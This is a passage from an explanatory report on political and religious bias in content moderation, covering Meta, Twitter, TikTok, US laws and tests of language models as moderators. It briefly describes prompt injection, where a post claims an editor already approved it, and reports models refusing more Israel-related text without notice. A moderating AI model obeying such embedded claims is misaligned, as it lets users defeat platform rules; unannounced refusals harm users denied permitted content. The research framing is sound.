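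BSR recommended that Meta track attacks on particular groups, including antisemitic and Islamophobic attacks. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) abandoned the idea, citing limited resources and other priorities. Without this tracking, later complaints are difficult to assess. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports Meta's denial that its move toward waiting for user reports in January 2025 made antisemitism worse. Meta may be correct, but the tracking would have let it demonstrate this.

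Jewish users also complain about wrongful removals. Silbiger's (2026) opinion article, *Facebook Can Silence Jewish Voices, But Apparently Can't Find the Nazis*, accuses Meta of restricting Jewish and pro-Israel users while leaving Nazi material online. Meta could plausibly be making both errors. In one Oversight Board case, Meta had initially removed a post responding to antisemitism because it treated the post as praise of a listed person. Human Rights Watch heard similar complaints that anti-Palestinian comments were left online. When one user reported the comment "Make Gaza a parking lot", Instagram decided that it broke no rule.

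Software that searches for words and names can easily remove posts that quote or condemn hatred, because they contain the expected words, and also miss hatred expressed in other terms. Evidence that antisemitic posts stay up therefore doesn't refute the evidence that Meta removes too many Palestinian posts. Lowering the threshold for removing Arabic posts would do nothing about antisemitism in Hungarian.

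### Repairs and audits up to 2026

Meta had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech by September 2022. Meta (2023) announced that its systems would learn to recognize Arabic dialects, and in November 2024 the company began sending Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand their dialect. By mid-2025 Meta counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four that it says it was already following when BSR reported. It said that publishing these updates did not mean it accepted BSR's findings.

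Complaints continued after these fixes. Arria (2026), in *Power & Pushback*, described a report on 3,520 cases in which Meta had suppressed content about Palestine. The cases included suspended accounts, reduced visibility and restricted content, according to The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026). The Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh (2026) has documented Meta's moderation for five years, with Utrecht University and Birzeit University among its academic partners.

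The 3,520 cases are more than three times as many as Human Rights Watch analyzed, but a larger count doesn't establish a higher rate. To establish one, researchers would need a random sample of Arabic and Hebrew posts that Meta's rules permit, including those it had removed, and people fluent in each dialect to judge them. Meta has the posts, but it told the Board in 2024 that it did not intend to share results by language, though it had begun to measure accuracy for separate types of violation within the policy on dangerous organizations. The new routing system also allowed Meta to compare wrongful removals in Palestinian Arabic before and after November 2024, but in its final update Meta reported only that it expected errors to fall.

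## Unequal suspensions on Twitter and the dispute over neutral rules

Nobody outside Meta knows how often Arabic and Hebrew posts break its rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap in removals comes from what people post. For Twitter (now X), researchers have measured users' behavior as well as their suspensions. American conservatives had long complained that Twitter suspended them more often than it suspended liberals. In October 2024, Mohsen Mosleh, Qi Yang, Tauhid Zaman, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a study in Nature that confirmed the gap and offered an explanation other than bias.

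*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users, chosen at random from 100,000 who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. Half had used #Trump2020 at least once, and half had used #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

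The team then looked at the news each user had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news categories. Many conservatives think fact-checkers are biased, so a politically balanced panel of 970 Republicans and Democrats rated the sites too. By the panel's ratings, the median Trump user had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden user. The Trump group still shared far more low-quality links when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings.

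The panel gave relatively high ratings to the conservative New York Post and Daily Mail as well as The New York Times, and its lowest to sites such as Before It's News, according to the libertarian magazine Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* The researchers found the same pattern in seven other datasets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries. Accounts in the Trump group were also more likely to be bots, according to The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias*, which gives a platform another neutral reason to suspend them.

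### What the gap can prove

Mosleh and his co-authors concluded that even a politically neutral policy against misinformation would punish conservatives more. As a hypothetical example, suppose each link to a low-quality site has a 1 percent chance of getting the user suspended, whoever posts it. Someone who shares 5 such links has a 4.9 percent chance of suspension, and someone who shares 20 has an 18.2 percent chance. But a biased platform could produce almost the same gap in suspensions among users who behave identically.

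| | Different behavior, same enforcement | Same behavior, biased enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality links per Biden user | 5 | 10 |
| Low-quality links per Trump user | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of suspension per link, Biden user | 1% | 0.5% |
| Chance of suspension per link, Trump user | 1% | 2% |
| Biden users suspended | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Trump users suspended | 18.2% | 18.3% |

These platforms look the same in the last two rows. The Nature study supplies the first two rows for Twitter, which show that the two groups behaved differently. It does not supply the middle rows, because the researchers didn't know why Twitter suspended each account. They say their analysis does not exclude the possibility that Twitter also enforced its rules unfairly.

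The timing also matters because the nine months included the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, after which Twitter suspended tens of thousands of accounts promoting QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy theory. Trump supporters had more reason than Biden supporters to share claims that the election was stolen. Reason suggests that Democrats were more likely to share dubious explanations for their loss in 2016. People who post election hashtags also differ from most voters, so the study does not show that conservatives in general share more misinformation.

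Researchers on fairness distinguish two kinds of test that fit this dispute. An outcome test compares the share of each side that a platform punishes. A treatment test compares how the platform handles posts that are alike in everything except viewpoint. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, state both formally. The outcome test, which they call independence, requires that

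P(removed | left) = P(removed | right).

The treatment test, called separation, requires that

P(removed | left, J) = P(removed | right, J)

for every value of J, where J stands for the features that justify removal, such as hate speech. Among posts that break no rule, separation means that both sides lose the same share, which is an equal error burden.

Early complaints about Twitter relied on outcomes, such as who was suspended. The political scientist Richard Hanania counted prominent, politically active people whom Twitter had suspended since 2006 and argued that the result undermined its claims of neutrality. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *Does Twitter Have an Anti-Conservative Bias* points out that he chose cases a mainstream news outlet had covered. His list therefore also reflected which suspensions editors found interesting.

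Passing a treatment test would not show that the rules themselves are neutral, because somebody has to decide what belongs in J. In the dam example, the ban on calls to destroy infrastructure would pass easily, though it affects only the dam's opponents. A ban on claims that an election was stolen likewise affects whichever side lost.

A rule against a different kind of behavior might burden liberals more. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, studied how more than 13 million Twitter users shared messages by members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. Liberals shared messages that a standard classifier rated as relatively more toxic. A strict rule against toxic language could have removed more posts by liberals, at least among posts sharing messages by members of Congress. On YouTube, though, Jiang and colleagues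 found significantly more swearing in the comments under right-leaning videos, so the side a rule burdens can vary by platform.

Platforms can defend some of their choices by pointing to public opinion. In the survey experiment *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, respondents chose to remove posts denying the Holocaust 71 percent of the time, posts denying an election result 69 percent and posts denying climate change 58 percent. Broad support makes a rule more legitimate but doesn't make it neutral, and a majority can want to remove a claim that later turns out to be true or at least plausible.

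### Who decides what is misinformation

Conservatives object that what counts as "misinformation" depends on the beliefs of the people who define it. *Study*, an opinion article in the conservative magazine The New American, attacked the Nature study for relying on fact-checkers and pointed out that the fact-checking site Snopes had admitted errors. The balanced panel's ratings largely resolve this complaint, since Republicans also rated the sites the Trump group shared as poor.

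The objection is harder to answer when it concerns particular claims. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said COVID-19 was man-made, which also put posts suggesting it had come from a laboratory at risk of removal. It dropped the ban in May 2021, as American officials were taking the laboratory theory more seriously, and the origin of the virus is still disputed. Conservatives were more likely to believe the theory, so they probably lost more posts to the mistake. Careful reviewers would not have corrected it, because the error was in the rule, as with the ban on "shaheed".

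Website ratings cannot reveal this kind of error. In October 2020, the month the Nature study covers, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about the contents of a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. Its chief executive later called that a mistake. The panel rated the New York Post as relatively trustworthy, so a policy based on its ratings would probably have allowed the links.

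The best reply is that the gap remains even when people from both parties judge individual posts. X's Community Notes program lets users write corrections to posts and publishes those that raters who usually disagree both find helpful. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that this process flagged 2.3 times more posts by Republicans than by Democrats, and found no meaningful surplus of Republicans among X's users that could explain the gap. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Nature study, but here volunteers made the judgments. Because volunteers choose which posts to examine, the ratio could partly reflect what catches their attention.

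This reply convincingly explains the size of the gap. Conservatives who accept the judgments of their own side's raters should expect a fair policy against misinformation to affect them more during these years. But the reply doesn't justify Facebook's rule about COVID-19, which the company adopted without agreement between raters from both sides. A platform could reduce the danger by removing only claims that raters from both sides reject and attaching notes to the rest, since a note does less damage than a removal or a strike if the claim later proves plausible.

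### Posts that differ only in viewpoint

To test whether a platform treats two sides differently, an auditor would write pairs of posts that differ only in viewpoint, such as two posts that accuse a Republican and a Democratic senator of the same crime in the same words. The auditor would post them from similar accounts, in random order, and count the removals on each side. The auditor should also include some identical pairs to measure how often the platform treats identical posts differently.

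If a platform wrongly removes 1 percent of one side's posts and 2 percent of the other's, an auditor would need about 2,300 posts from each side to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The platform's spam filter would probably remove thousands of similar political posts from new accounts as spam. Researchers can much more easily test language model moderators with posts that differ only in political side, because nobody has to publish them. Audits of real platforms have mostly used rougher comparisons.

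One of the most recent audits is of TikTok, which users often accuse of "shadow banning", or quietly showing their videos to fewer people. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) followed 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, and American immigration enforcement. They recorded the views, likes, comments, shares and saves of 2,753 videos every hour from April 3 to April 28, 2026.

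When they compared all the hourly records at once, the two sides' views per follower differed so much that the odds of a gap that large arising by chance appeared to be less than one in 10<sup>140</sup>. But each hourly record of a video is nearly a copy of the one before it, and the videos came from only a few dozen accounts. When Ibrahim and Girmay gave each account a single value, the gap disappeared. They also randomly shuffled the political labels among the accounts 3,000 times, so that any difference between the sides would be meaningless. Counting every hour still produced a significant difference in 95 percent of the shuffles, compared with 4 percent when counting each account once.

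The sides also differed in ways unrelated to their politics. The typical pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the typical pro-Israeli one. TikTok views don't rise in proportion to followers, so measuring views per follower makes big accounts look suppressed. Pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic. Among English videos alone, Ibrahim and Girmay again found no significant gap in reach.

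These results don't rule out suppression altogether. If neither side had an advantage, an account picked at random from one side would have greater reach than one picked at random from the other half the time. The TikTok data rule out only an advantage large enough to put the same side ahead in more than about three out of four such pairings, so there could still be a smaller penalty that campaigners would care about. The immigration topic had too few accounts to support any conclusion. The accounts on each side covered a similar range of sizes but were not matched one to one, and the study measured views rather than wrongful removals.

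Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view. Ibrahim and Girmay think this reflects a more engaged audience. It could also happen if TikTok showed the videos mainly to people who already agreed with them, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without TikTok's own records. Experiments inside a platform can provide better evidence. Ibrahim and Girmay cite one at Twitter that compared users with a randomly chosen group who did not get the algorithm's ranking. It found that the ranking amplified right-leaning content in six of the seven countries studied, but found no significant link between an individual politician's party and the amplification.

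A 2025 test of Gmail used more closely matched messages, but only one pair. Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, made a video of two nearly identical emails, one leading to the Republican donation site WinRed and the other to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. Gmail put a warning on only the WinRed email. Reason (2025) reported that each email linked to a Google document, which in turn linked to the donation site.

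A single pair of emails is weak evidence even if the video is accurate. A filter that flagged such emails at random 10 percent of the time would have a 9 percent chance of flagging the Republican email and passing the Democratic one. People are also more likely to publicize a test that confirms their complaint. If WinRed's customers sent more unwanted mail than ActBlue's, a filter that learned from users' spam reports could also distrust the WinRed link without reacting to politics. Krebs on Security (2025), a site about computer crime, took the view that the filters were working as intended.

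Platforms enforce their rules erratically enough to make such a test misleading. After Donald Trump tweeted on election night in 2020 that his opponents were trying to steal the election, supporters copied his tweet word for word. *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* found that Twitter put warning labels on several of the copies but not on others, although people posted most of them within ten minutes of one another. Viewpoint cannot explain the difference because the copies were identical. An auditor who compared an unlabeled copy with a labeled Democratic tweet could have concluded that Twitter favored Trump, while another pair could have suggested the opposite.

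*How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024), from the technology news organization The Markup, describes how its journalists collected complaints from Instagram users and designed experiments to re-create them on 82 new accounts and 14 existing ones. The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) reports that Instagram heavily demoted nongraphic images of war and hid comments without telling anyone. This is good evidence that people were right about hidden restrictions. But it doesn't establish that Instagram favored one side, because demoting images of a war affects everyone who posts about it.

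Human moderators can be biased more directly. Volunteer moderators on Reddit were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own, according to the University of Michigan's *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*. The research covered over a hundred communities, some of which may prefer to exclude political opponents. Even so, sending a political post to a person with strong views can replace a classifier's uneven errors with a partisan judgment.

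Among the older audits, the one by Jiang and colleagues came closest to matching posts in large numbers. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson first reported it in *Bias Misperceived* (2019). They captured 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos in January and June 2018, and treated comments that vanished in between as removed. Comments under right-leaning videos vanished significantly more often. The researchers then matched comments with similar features, including swearing, the video's dislikes, the channel's extremeness and whether fact-checkers had found the video false. After matching, the difference was no longer significant.

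That is decent evidence against a simple story of anti-conservative bias at YouTube in 2018, but the matching has weaknesses. The researchers knew the political leaning of each video but not of each commenter, and a comment under a right-leaning video may come from a liberal. The data also excluded comments that software had deleted before the January capture. If opponents mass-disliked and reported right-leaning videos, matching on dislikes would treat the resulting removals as justified. Jiang and colleagues therefore urged platforms to preserve removed posts so that researchers could examine them.

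### The Texas and Florida laws

In 2021 Florida passed SB 7072, which bars large platforms from banning candidates for office and requires them to apply their moderation standards "in a consistent manner". Texas passed HB 20, which forbids the largest platforms to remove or demote posts because of the viewpoint they express. NetChoice and CCIA, trade associations whose members include big technology companies, sued to block both laws as "must-carry" statutes, which force a platform to publish content it would rather leave out.

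A federal appeals court mostly sided with the companies over Florida's law, and another upheld the Texas law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024) the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and sent the cases back. The associations had asked the courts to strike the laws down entirely, but the lower courts had looked mainly at how the laws applied to feeds such as Facebook's, not to other services such as direct messages. The majority also said that choosing and arranging other people's posts is expression that the First Amendment protects. It wrote that a state may not interfere with a feed "simply because it would prefer a different mix of messages."

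The Florida case went back to Judge Robert Hinkle, who had blocked the law in 2021. In June 2026 he refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial, according to Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026). Florida argued that algorithms, rather than people, decide what users see. Hinkle rejected this argument because people write the platforms' standards and build them into the algorithms. Techdirt, which has long opposed these laws, expects the platforms to win.

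Automation could still affect a platform's legal protection. *Moody* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to what users click on, with no content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes any expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content without defining the term. Meta probably wouldn't lose protection by shifting from human reviewers to AI, since its staff still write detailed rules. A platform that replaced its rulebook with one vague instruction to a language model would have a weaker claim to protection.

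The two laws also require different kinds of neutrality. Florida's consistency requirement mostly means applying rules evenly and repeatably. No platform could meet it literally, because even a very accurate system making 100 million decisions a day will sometimes treat identical posts differently, as Twitter did with the copies of Trump's tweet. Texas's ban on viewpoint discrimination would prevent more deliberate favoritism. But it would also stop a platform from removing praise of Nazism unless it also removed criticism of Nazism, apart from narrow exceptions such as specific threats. A company could comply by removing all posts on the subject, but that would leave everyone with less to read.

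Neither law clearly addresses moderation that suppresses a viewpoint without targeting it. The platform in the dam example could truthfully say that it had followed a consistent standard and ignored everyone's viewpoint. Brazil's equal-treatment order during its 2026 election raised a similar problem.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The federal government has tried consumer protection law instead. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked the public for accounts of what it called "Technology Platform Censorship", including bans and reduced visibility. The agency enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a company might be deceiving its customers if it tells them its rules are neutral but secretly enforces them against one party.

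The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, used the comments in a letter to the head of Google's parent company on August 28, 2025. *Ferguson letter Alphabet CEO re potential FTC Act violations* warned that Gmail might be breaking the law if it blocked Republican messages but let through similar Democratic ones. That is the right comparison, but his evidence was a press report about Targeted Victory's complaint and the comments people had sent in. Like the reports that Human Rights Watch collected, those comments can show individual mistakes but not how often they affect each party's messages.

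The inquiry had moved on to YouTube by the following summer. *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (MediaPost, August 31, 2026) reported that the FTC was considering suing the company over its removal of users' videos. YouTube could respond to such a lawsuit with the argument that most of the Supreme Court supported in *Moody*, because the First Amendment binds federal agencies as well as states. That defense would be weaker if YouTube had broken specific promises about neutrality.

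The FTC can demand internal records that outside researchers lack, so an investigation could obtain a random sample of removed videos along with similar ones that YouTube left up. If people from both parties then judged the videos without knowing what YouTube had decided, the FTC could compare the rates of wrongful removal directly.

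## Language models as moderators: what tests on contested posts show

Researchers can test a language model in ways that are nearly impossible on a live platform. They can submit the same post a hundred times, change one word or rewrite the rule, all without publishing anything. These tests have become more important as companies such as Meta give models review work that people used to do.

### How a written rule becomes a prompt

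A platform can use a language model as a moderator without training it on the platform's own past decisions. The platform puts its written rule and the post into one prompt and asks whether the post breaks the rule, an approach engineers call "policy as prompt". In the town divided over a dam, the prompt might contain the ban on threats, a sentence explaining that attacks on a building project are not threats against people, and the slogan "Bury the dam". The model would return a verdict and a short reason, such as "Keep, because the slogan is about a dam".

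A classifier learns the rule from thousands of posts that people have labeled. If the platform changes the rule, staff may need weeks to label new examples before they can retrain the classifier. With policy as prompt, they edit a sentence in the prompt instead. Neumann and colleagues point out that staff still have to agree on the new wording, test it and try it out. Agreeing can be the slow part, as it was with Meta's ban on "shaheed".

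A platform that rents its model may not fully control the model's instructions. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack", in which the model developer's instructions rank above the platform's. If the developer has told the model to treat every slur as harmful, the model may do so even when the platform's rule lets members of a group reclaim one. Users can also try to steer the model through the text of their posts, for example by adding a line claiming that an editor has already approved the post. This is known as prompt injection.

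A language model's confidence is harder to gauge than a classifier's. A model can be prompted to state how sure it is, but Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM Performance Predictors* that earlier research consistently found these statements unreliable and very sensitive to prompt wording. In their own moderation tests, asking models to reason step by step inflated the models' confidence and made it less accurate. The best models' stated confidence may now be accurate enough for a deferral band. In Yadav's small test of 14 leading models, the average error in the stated probability ranged from about 0.05 for the best GPT-5 models to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

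Bachar and colleagues let the model give four answers instead of two: yes, no, not enough evidence, and a rule too unclear to apply. A post with missing evidence goes to a senior reviewer, and an unclear rule goes to the people who write the policy. A second, much simpler model then uses the answer and several measures of confidence to predict whether the first model is wrong. Bachar and colleagues report that this balanced accuracy and cost better than any single measure of confidence, with models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba.

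Most of the team work at Zefr, a moderation vendor. They estimated the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose because of it. Removing a harmless but unpopular opinion may lose a company no customers, so a platform that estimated costs this way would have little reason to pay for reviews of such posts.

### How well models follow a supplied rule

SafePyramid, the test in which GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0 percent of chatbot conversations, makes models look worse than they are. Each conversation came with about 16 rules, and a mistake on any one of them made the whole answer count as wrong. If mistakes on different rules are independent, a model that is right about 96 percent of the time on each rule would get roughly 54 percent of conversations exactly right. The same accuracy per rule also roughly explains the lower score of 35.3 percent on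 policies with exceptions and conditions, because those policies had about 29 rules.

Models did better when Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant context. On the policies with exceptions, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 35.3 to 51.5 percent and the score of a smaller open model that OpenAI built for moderation from 2.0 to 42.3 percent. Models did worst on policies rewritten with invented concepts and terms, where GPT-5.5 scored 12.9 percent. These policies were the longest, but the implied error rate per rule also rose, from about 4 to about 6 percent. A platform that defines "harassment" or "hate" differently from most of the internet should therefore expect more mistakes.

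If a platform checks every post against 30 rules and the model wrongly reports a violation of each rule 1 percent of the time, it will flag 26 percent of harmless posts. This is a good reason to use the model only on posts that a classifier has already picked out, and to ask it only about the relevant rule.

Some of GPT-5.5's mistakes are especially relevant to political speech. It applied exceptions because of one related phrase, although the rest of the conversation showed that they didn't fit. It also sometimes treated a statement that the speaker had denied or attributed to somebody else as if the speaker endorsed it, and news reports and posts condemning abuse are full of such statements. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, and chatbot conversations differ from social media posts, but a platform should test for them before it lets a model decide alone on news reports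 and posts condemning abuse.

### Political personas

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested how much a political persona can shift a model's verdicts. They had six open models answer a 62-question political quiz as 200,000 invented personas, each given as a short description. For each model, they picked 400 personas with extreme views and had the model judge the same posts while playing each one.

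Giving a model a persona hardly changed its overall accuracy. On 10,000 posts, one of Alibaba's Qwen models was right 80.8 percent of the time with no persona and 81.3 percent on average with one. But accuracy combines wrongful removals and missed violations, so two moderators can be equally accurate while one removes far more posts. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 labeled 36.7 percent of the posts hateful with libertarian left-wing personas and 31.5 percent with authoritarian right-wing ones.

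The differences were larger in a set of 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. People had labeled all of them hateful, so every post the model cleared counted as a missed violation. The table shows the share that the same Llama model flagged.

| Target of the hateful posts | With left-wing personas | With right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
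| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |

If the platform replaced the left-wing personas with right-wing ones, it would miss 586 of every 1,000 hateful posts about left-wingers instead of 388, but only 241 of every 1,000 about right-wingers instead of 369. The larger Qwen text model also tended to protect the persona's own side, but the smallest Llama flagged more posts of every kind when given a left-wing persona. Bigger models may be better at imitating a partisan, although the models compared also come from different companies.

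A sensible platform would not tell its moderator to be partisan, and these models are now old. The experiment shows how much instructions can bias a model, not how biased it is without them. But a policy prompt may contain milder instructions, such as "protect vulnerable communities" or "when in doubt, allow free expression". A platform that checked only overall accuracy could easily miss the political effect of such instructions.

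### Changing only the identity

A researcher can find a model's default leaning by changing one detail of a post and checking whether the verdict changes. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) uses a test of this kind. The model receives a file on a flagged post, with guidelines for deciding whether to remove it, keep it or send it to a human reviewer. The evidence is ambiguous enough that a model following the guidelines could reasonably decide either way. The versions of the file differ in one phrase, which mentions a Muslim in one version and a Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular person in the others.

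Posts near the boundary are a good choice for testing models, because a model's slight leaning would rarely change its verdict on an obvious threat. The numbers in Mohammad and Sheikh's draft are placeholders, so the draft offers a method but no evidence about any model.

The method also needs a control, because its main measure is the average size of the difference between paired verdicts, ignoring direction, and random variation can increase it. Suppose "keep" counts as 0 and "review" as 0.5, and a model picks between them at random whatever the identity. Paired verdicts would differ half the time, so the measure would be 25 percentage points without any bias. Averaging five answers for each version would still leave a gap of about 12 points. Mohammad and Sheikh also plan to report the direction of the differences, which would average out to zero in this case. Researchers could also run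 the same version twice to measure the noise.

A related question is whether the speaker's identity changes a model's verdict. In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to posts and found that some hate speech verdicts flipped. The share that flipped depended on the ethnicity and was smaller for larger models.

A verdict that changes with the speaker's identity isn't always a mistake, since the speaker may be reclaiming a slur. Hiding identity from the model would prevent some unfair changes but also remove that context. It would make more sense to hide identity when the rule doesn't depend on it, as with a ban on threats, and to show it when the rule makes an exception for members of the targeted group.

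### Different models, different verdicts

Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree often. If each judges 90 percent of posts correctly and they never misjudge the same post, they disagree on 20 percent of posts. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 18 percent. Gomez, Machado and colleagues described this problem in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), which Neumann and colleagues cite. When equally accurate models disagree about a post, the outcome for the user depends on which model the company happened to choose.

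*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each sentence was a template filled in with one of 125 groups, so the systems were tested on the same insults about Christians, Muslims, Republicans or police officers. Most of the sentences were hateful, and the rest were neutral or positive. The systems included general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective.

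Hateful sentences about "woke people" scored 0.943 on average with Mistral's moderation service and 0.417 with OpenAI's. For hateful sentences about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.588 with GPT-4o and Perspective to 0.970 with Mistral's service. Scores from different systems aren't directly comparable because each system has its own threshold for flagging a sentence, which Fasching and Lelkes worked out to be about 0.63 for Mistral's service and about 0.40 for OpenAI's. Even allowing for the different thresholds, Mistral's service would have flagged almost all the sentences about "woke people", while OpenAI's average was barely above its threshold.

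Some of the gaps reflect different answers to policy questions. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.02 and 0.03. Claude gave high scores to sentences that combined a racial slur with praise, while OpenAI's service mostly scored them below 0.15. People disagree about whether praising a Klan member should count as hate speech and whether a slur is always harmful. A platform that supplies only a vague instruction lets the model's developer answer these questions. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave no definition of hate speech, so a detailed policy in the prompt would probably narrow the gaps. The test also used templates instead of real posts, and newer models have replaced the ones it covered.

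Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, conclude from their work on hate speech detection that safety training alone is not the best explanation for the differences between models. They think researchers should look at the censorship that companies actually deploy.

A developer can also change its model after a platform has chosen it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that regularly gives models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and asks them to repeat it. The models refused between 1.2 and 3.9 percent of the time. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more pages related to Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing material about abortion pills. OpenAI had not announced either change.

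Refusing to repeat an article is different from deciding that a post breaks a rule. Many refusals also had nothing to do with politics, and in 103 of GPT-4.1's first 166, the stated reason was the length of the text. But the study shows that a model's behavior on a political topic can change without notice. A platform that uses such a model could start removing more posts about Israel without changing its policy. To detect this, it could run a fixed set of contested posts through the model every week and investigate when the decisions change.

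### One model for a whole platform

When one model decides for everyone, its leaning affects every contested post. Human reviewers lean too, but in different directions, so their errors partly cancel. In the dam example, suppose a reviewer who supports the dam wrongly removes 10 percent of the opponents' harmless posts and 2 percent of the supporters', and a reviewer who opposes the dam does the reverse.

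| Who decides | Opponents' harmless posts removed | Supporters' harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, half from each camp | 6% | 6% |
| Reviewers, 70% of whom support the dam | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| One model that leans toward the dam | 10% | 2% |

If each camp writes 100 harmless posts, every row has 12 wrongful removals. A company that compared only the average error rate would see no difference between the model and the balanced team.

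A balanced team can be unfair to individuals, since someone's post might go to a friendly reviewer or a hostile one. The reviewers' errors cancel out only if the team is mixed.

If a user appeals a removal, a second human reviewer has a fair chance of disagreeing with the first, but the same model will nearly always reach the same verdict. When Yadav scored comments five times with a cheap commercial model, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.009. This consistency makes the rules more predictable for users, but an appeal against the model's leaning needs a person or at least a different model.

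Several platforms might also rent the same model. If one of them removed a post opposing the dam, the others could remove it too, unless their policies or thresholds differed.

### Correcting the leaning, or voting

Defenders of automation can fairly argue that bias is easier to find and fix in one model than in a thousand reviewers. A platform can run 1,000 harmless posts from each side of a dispute through the model in minutes. If the model removes 100 from one side and 20 from the other, the platform can correct it for all users at once. Retraining a large and changing workforce is much slower, and testing each reviewer on 2,000 posts would be impractical.

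This argument is strong when people agree on the right verdict. Telling the model in the prompt that "bury" is not a threat when it refers to a building would treat both camps alike and fix most of the gap. Some tendencies are harder to remove by rewording the prompt. Kath and colleagues describe research in which models trained mainly to follow instructions flagged too little abuse, while models trained on human ratings of their answers flagged too much. Each tendency held across several datasets and prompts. A platform could raise the threshold for a model that flags too much, but using one threshold for everybody would not close a gap between two camps.

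Measurement is less useful for posts like the one calling doctors who perform abortions murderers, because there is no agreed verdict against which the platform could count errors. The platform could pair the post with one calling abortion's opponents murderers and check whether the model treats both the same way. People would still argue about whether the two posts are equivalent. The model's developer or the platform's staff would have to decide, and their decision would apply to every similar post.

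Another reply is to let several models vote. If three models each make mistakes on 10 percent of posts, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only 2.8 percent. In practice, models learn from much of the same text, so they probably share many mistakes. Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining models to reduce the differences between groups, but they did not test this approach. Kath and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Three models voted on 48,330 labels for biased news, and classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as ones trained on experts' labels.

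Voting among personas has a different problem, because the outcome would depend on who was on the panel. In the experiment by Civelli and colleagues, at least one of the 400 Llama personas disagreed with the others on 96 percent of the posts attacking political groups. Where left-wing and right-wing personas split, the side with more members on the panel would usually win, and a panel with equal numbers would often tie.

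### Whether a split panel should go to a person

A tie in a panel of AI moderators might be the best reason to bring in a human reviewer. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested whether disagreement within such a panel predicts disagreement among people. They gave one cheap model, GPT-5.4-Nano, five roles, each with a different emphasis: harm, context, community norms, free expression and the law. Each role produced a verdict and a written justification for 1,000 English posts from a hate speech collection that keeps every human rating.

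Wawer and Chudziak measured how similar the five justifications were and whether at least four of the five verdicts matched. They proposed that a post is most likely to involve a clash of values when the justifications raise the same considerations but the verdicts differ. One post complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying what "we" had built. The harm and community norms roles favored removing it, the free expression and legal roles favored keeping it, and human raters were also sharply divided.

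| Justifications | Verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | At least four match | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | At least four match | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

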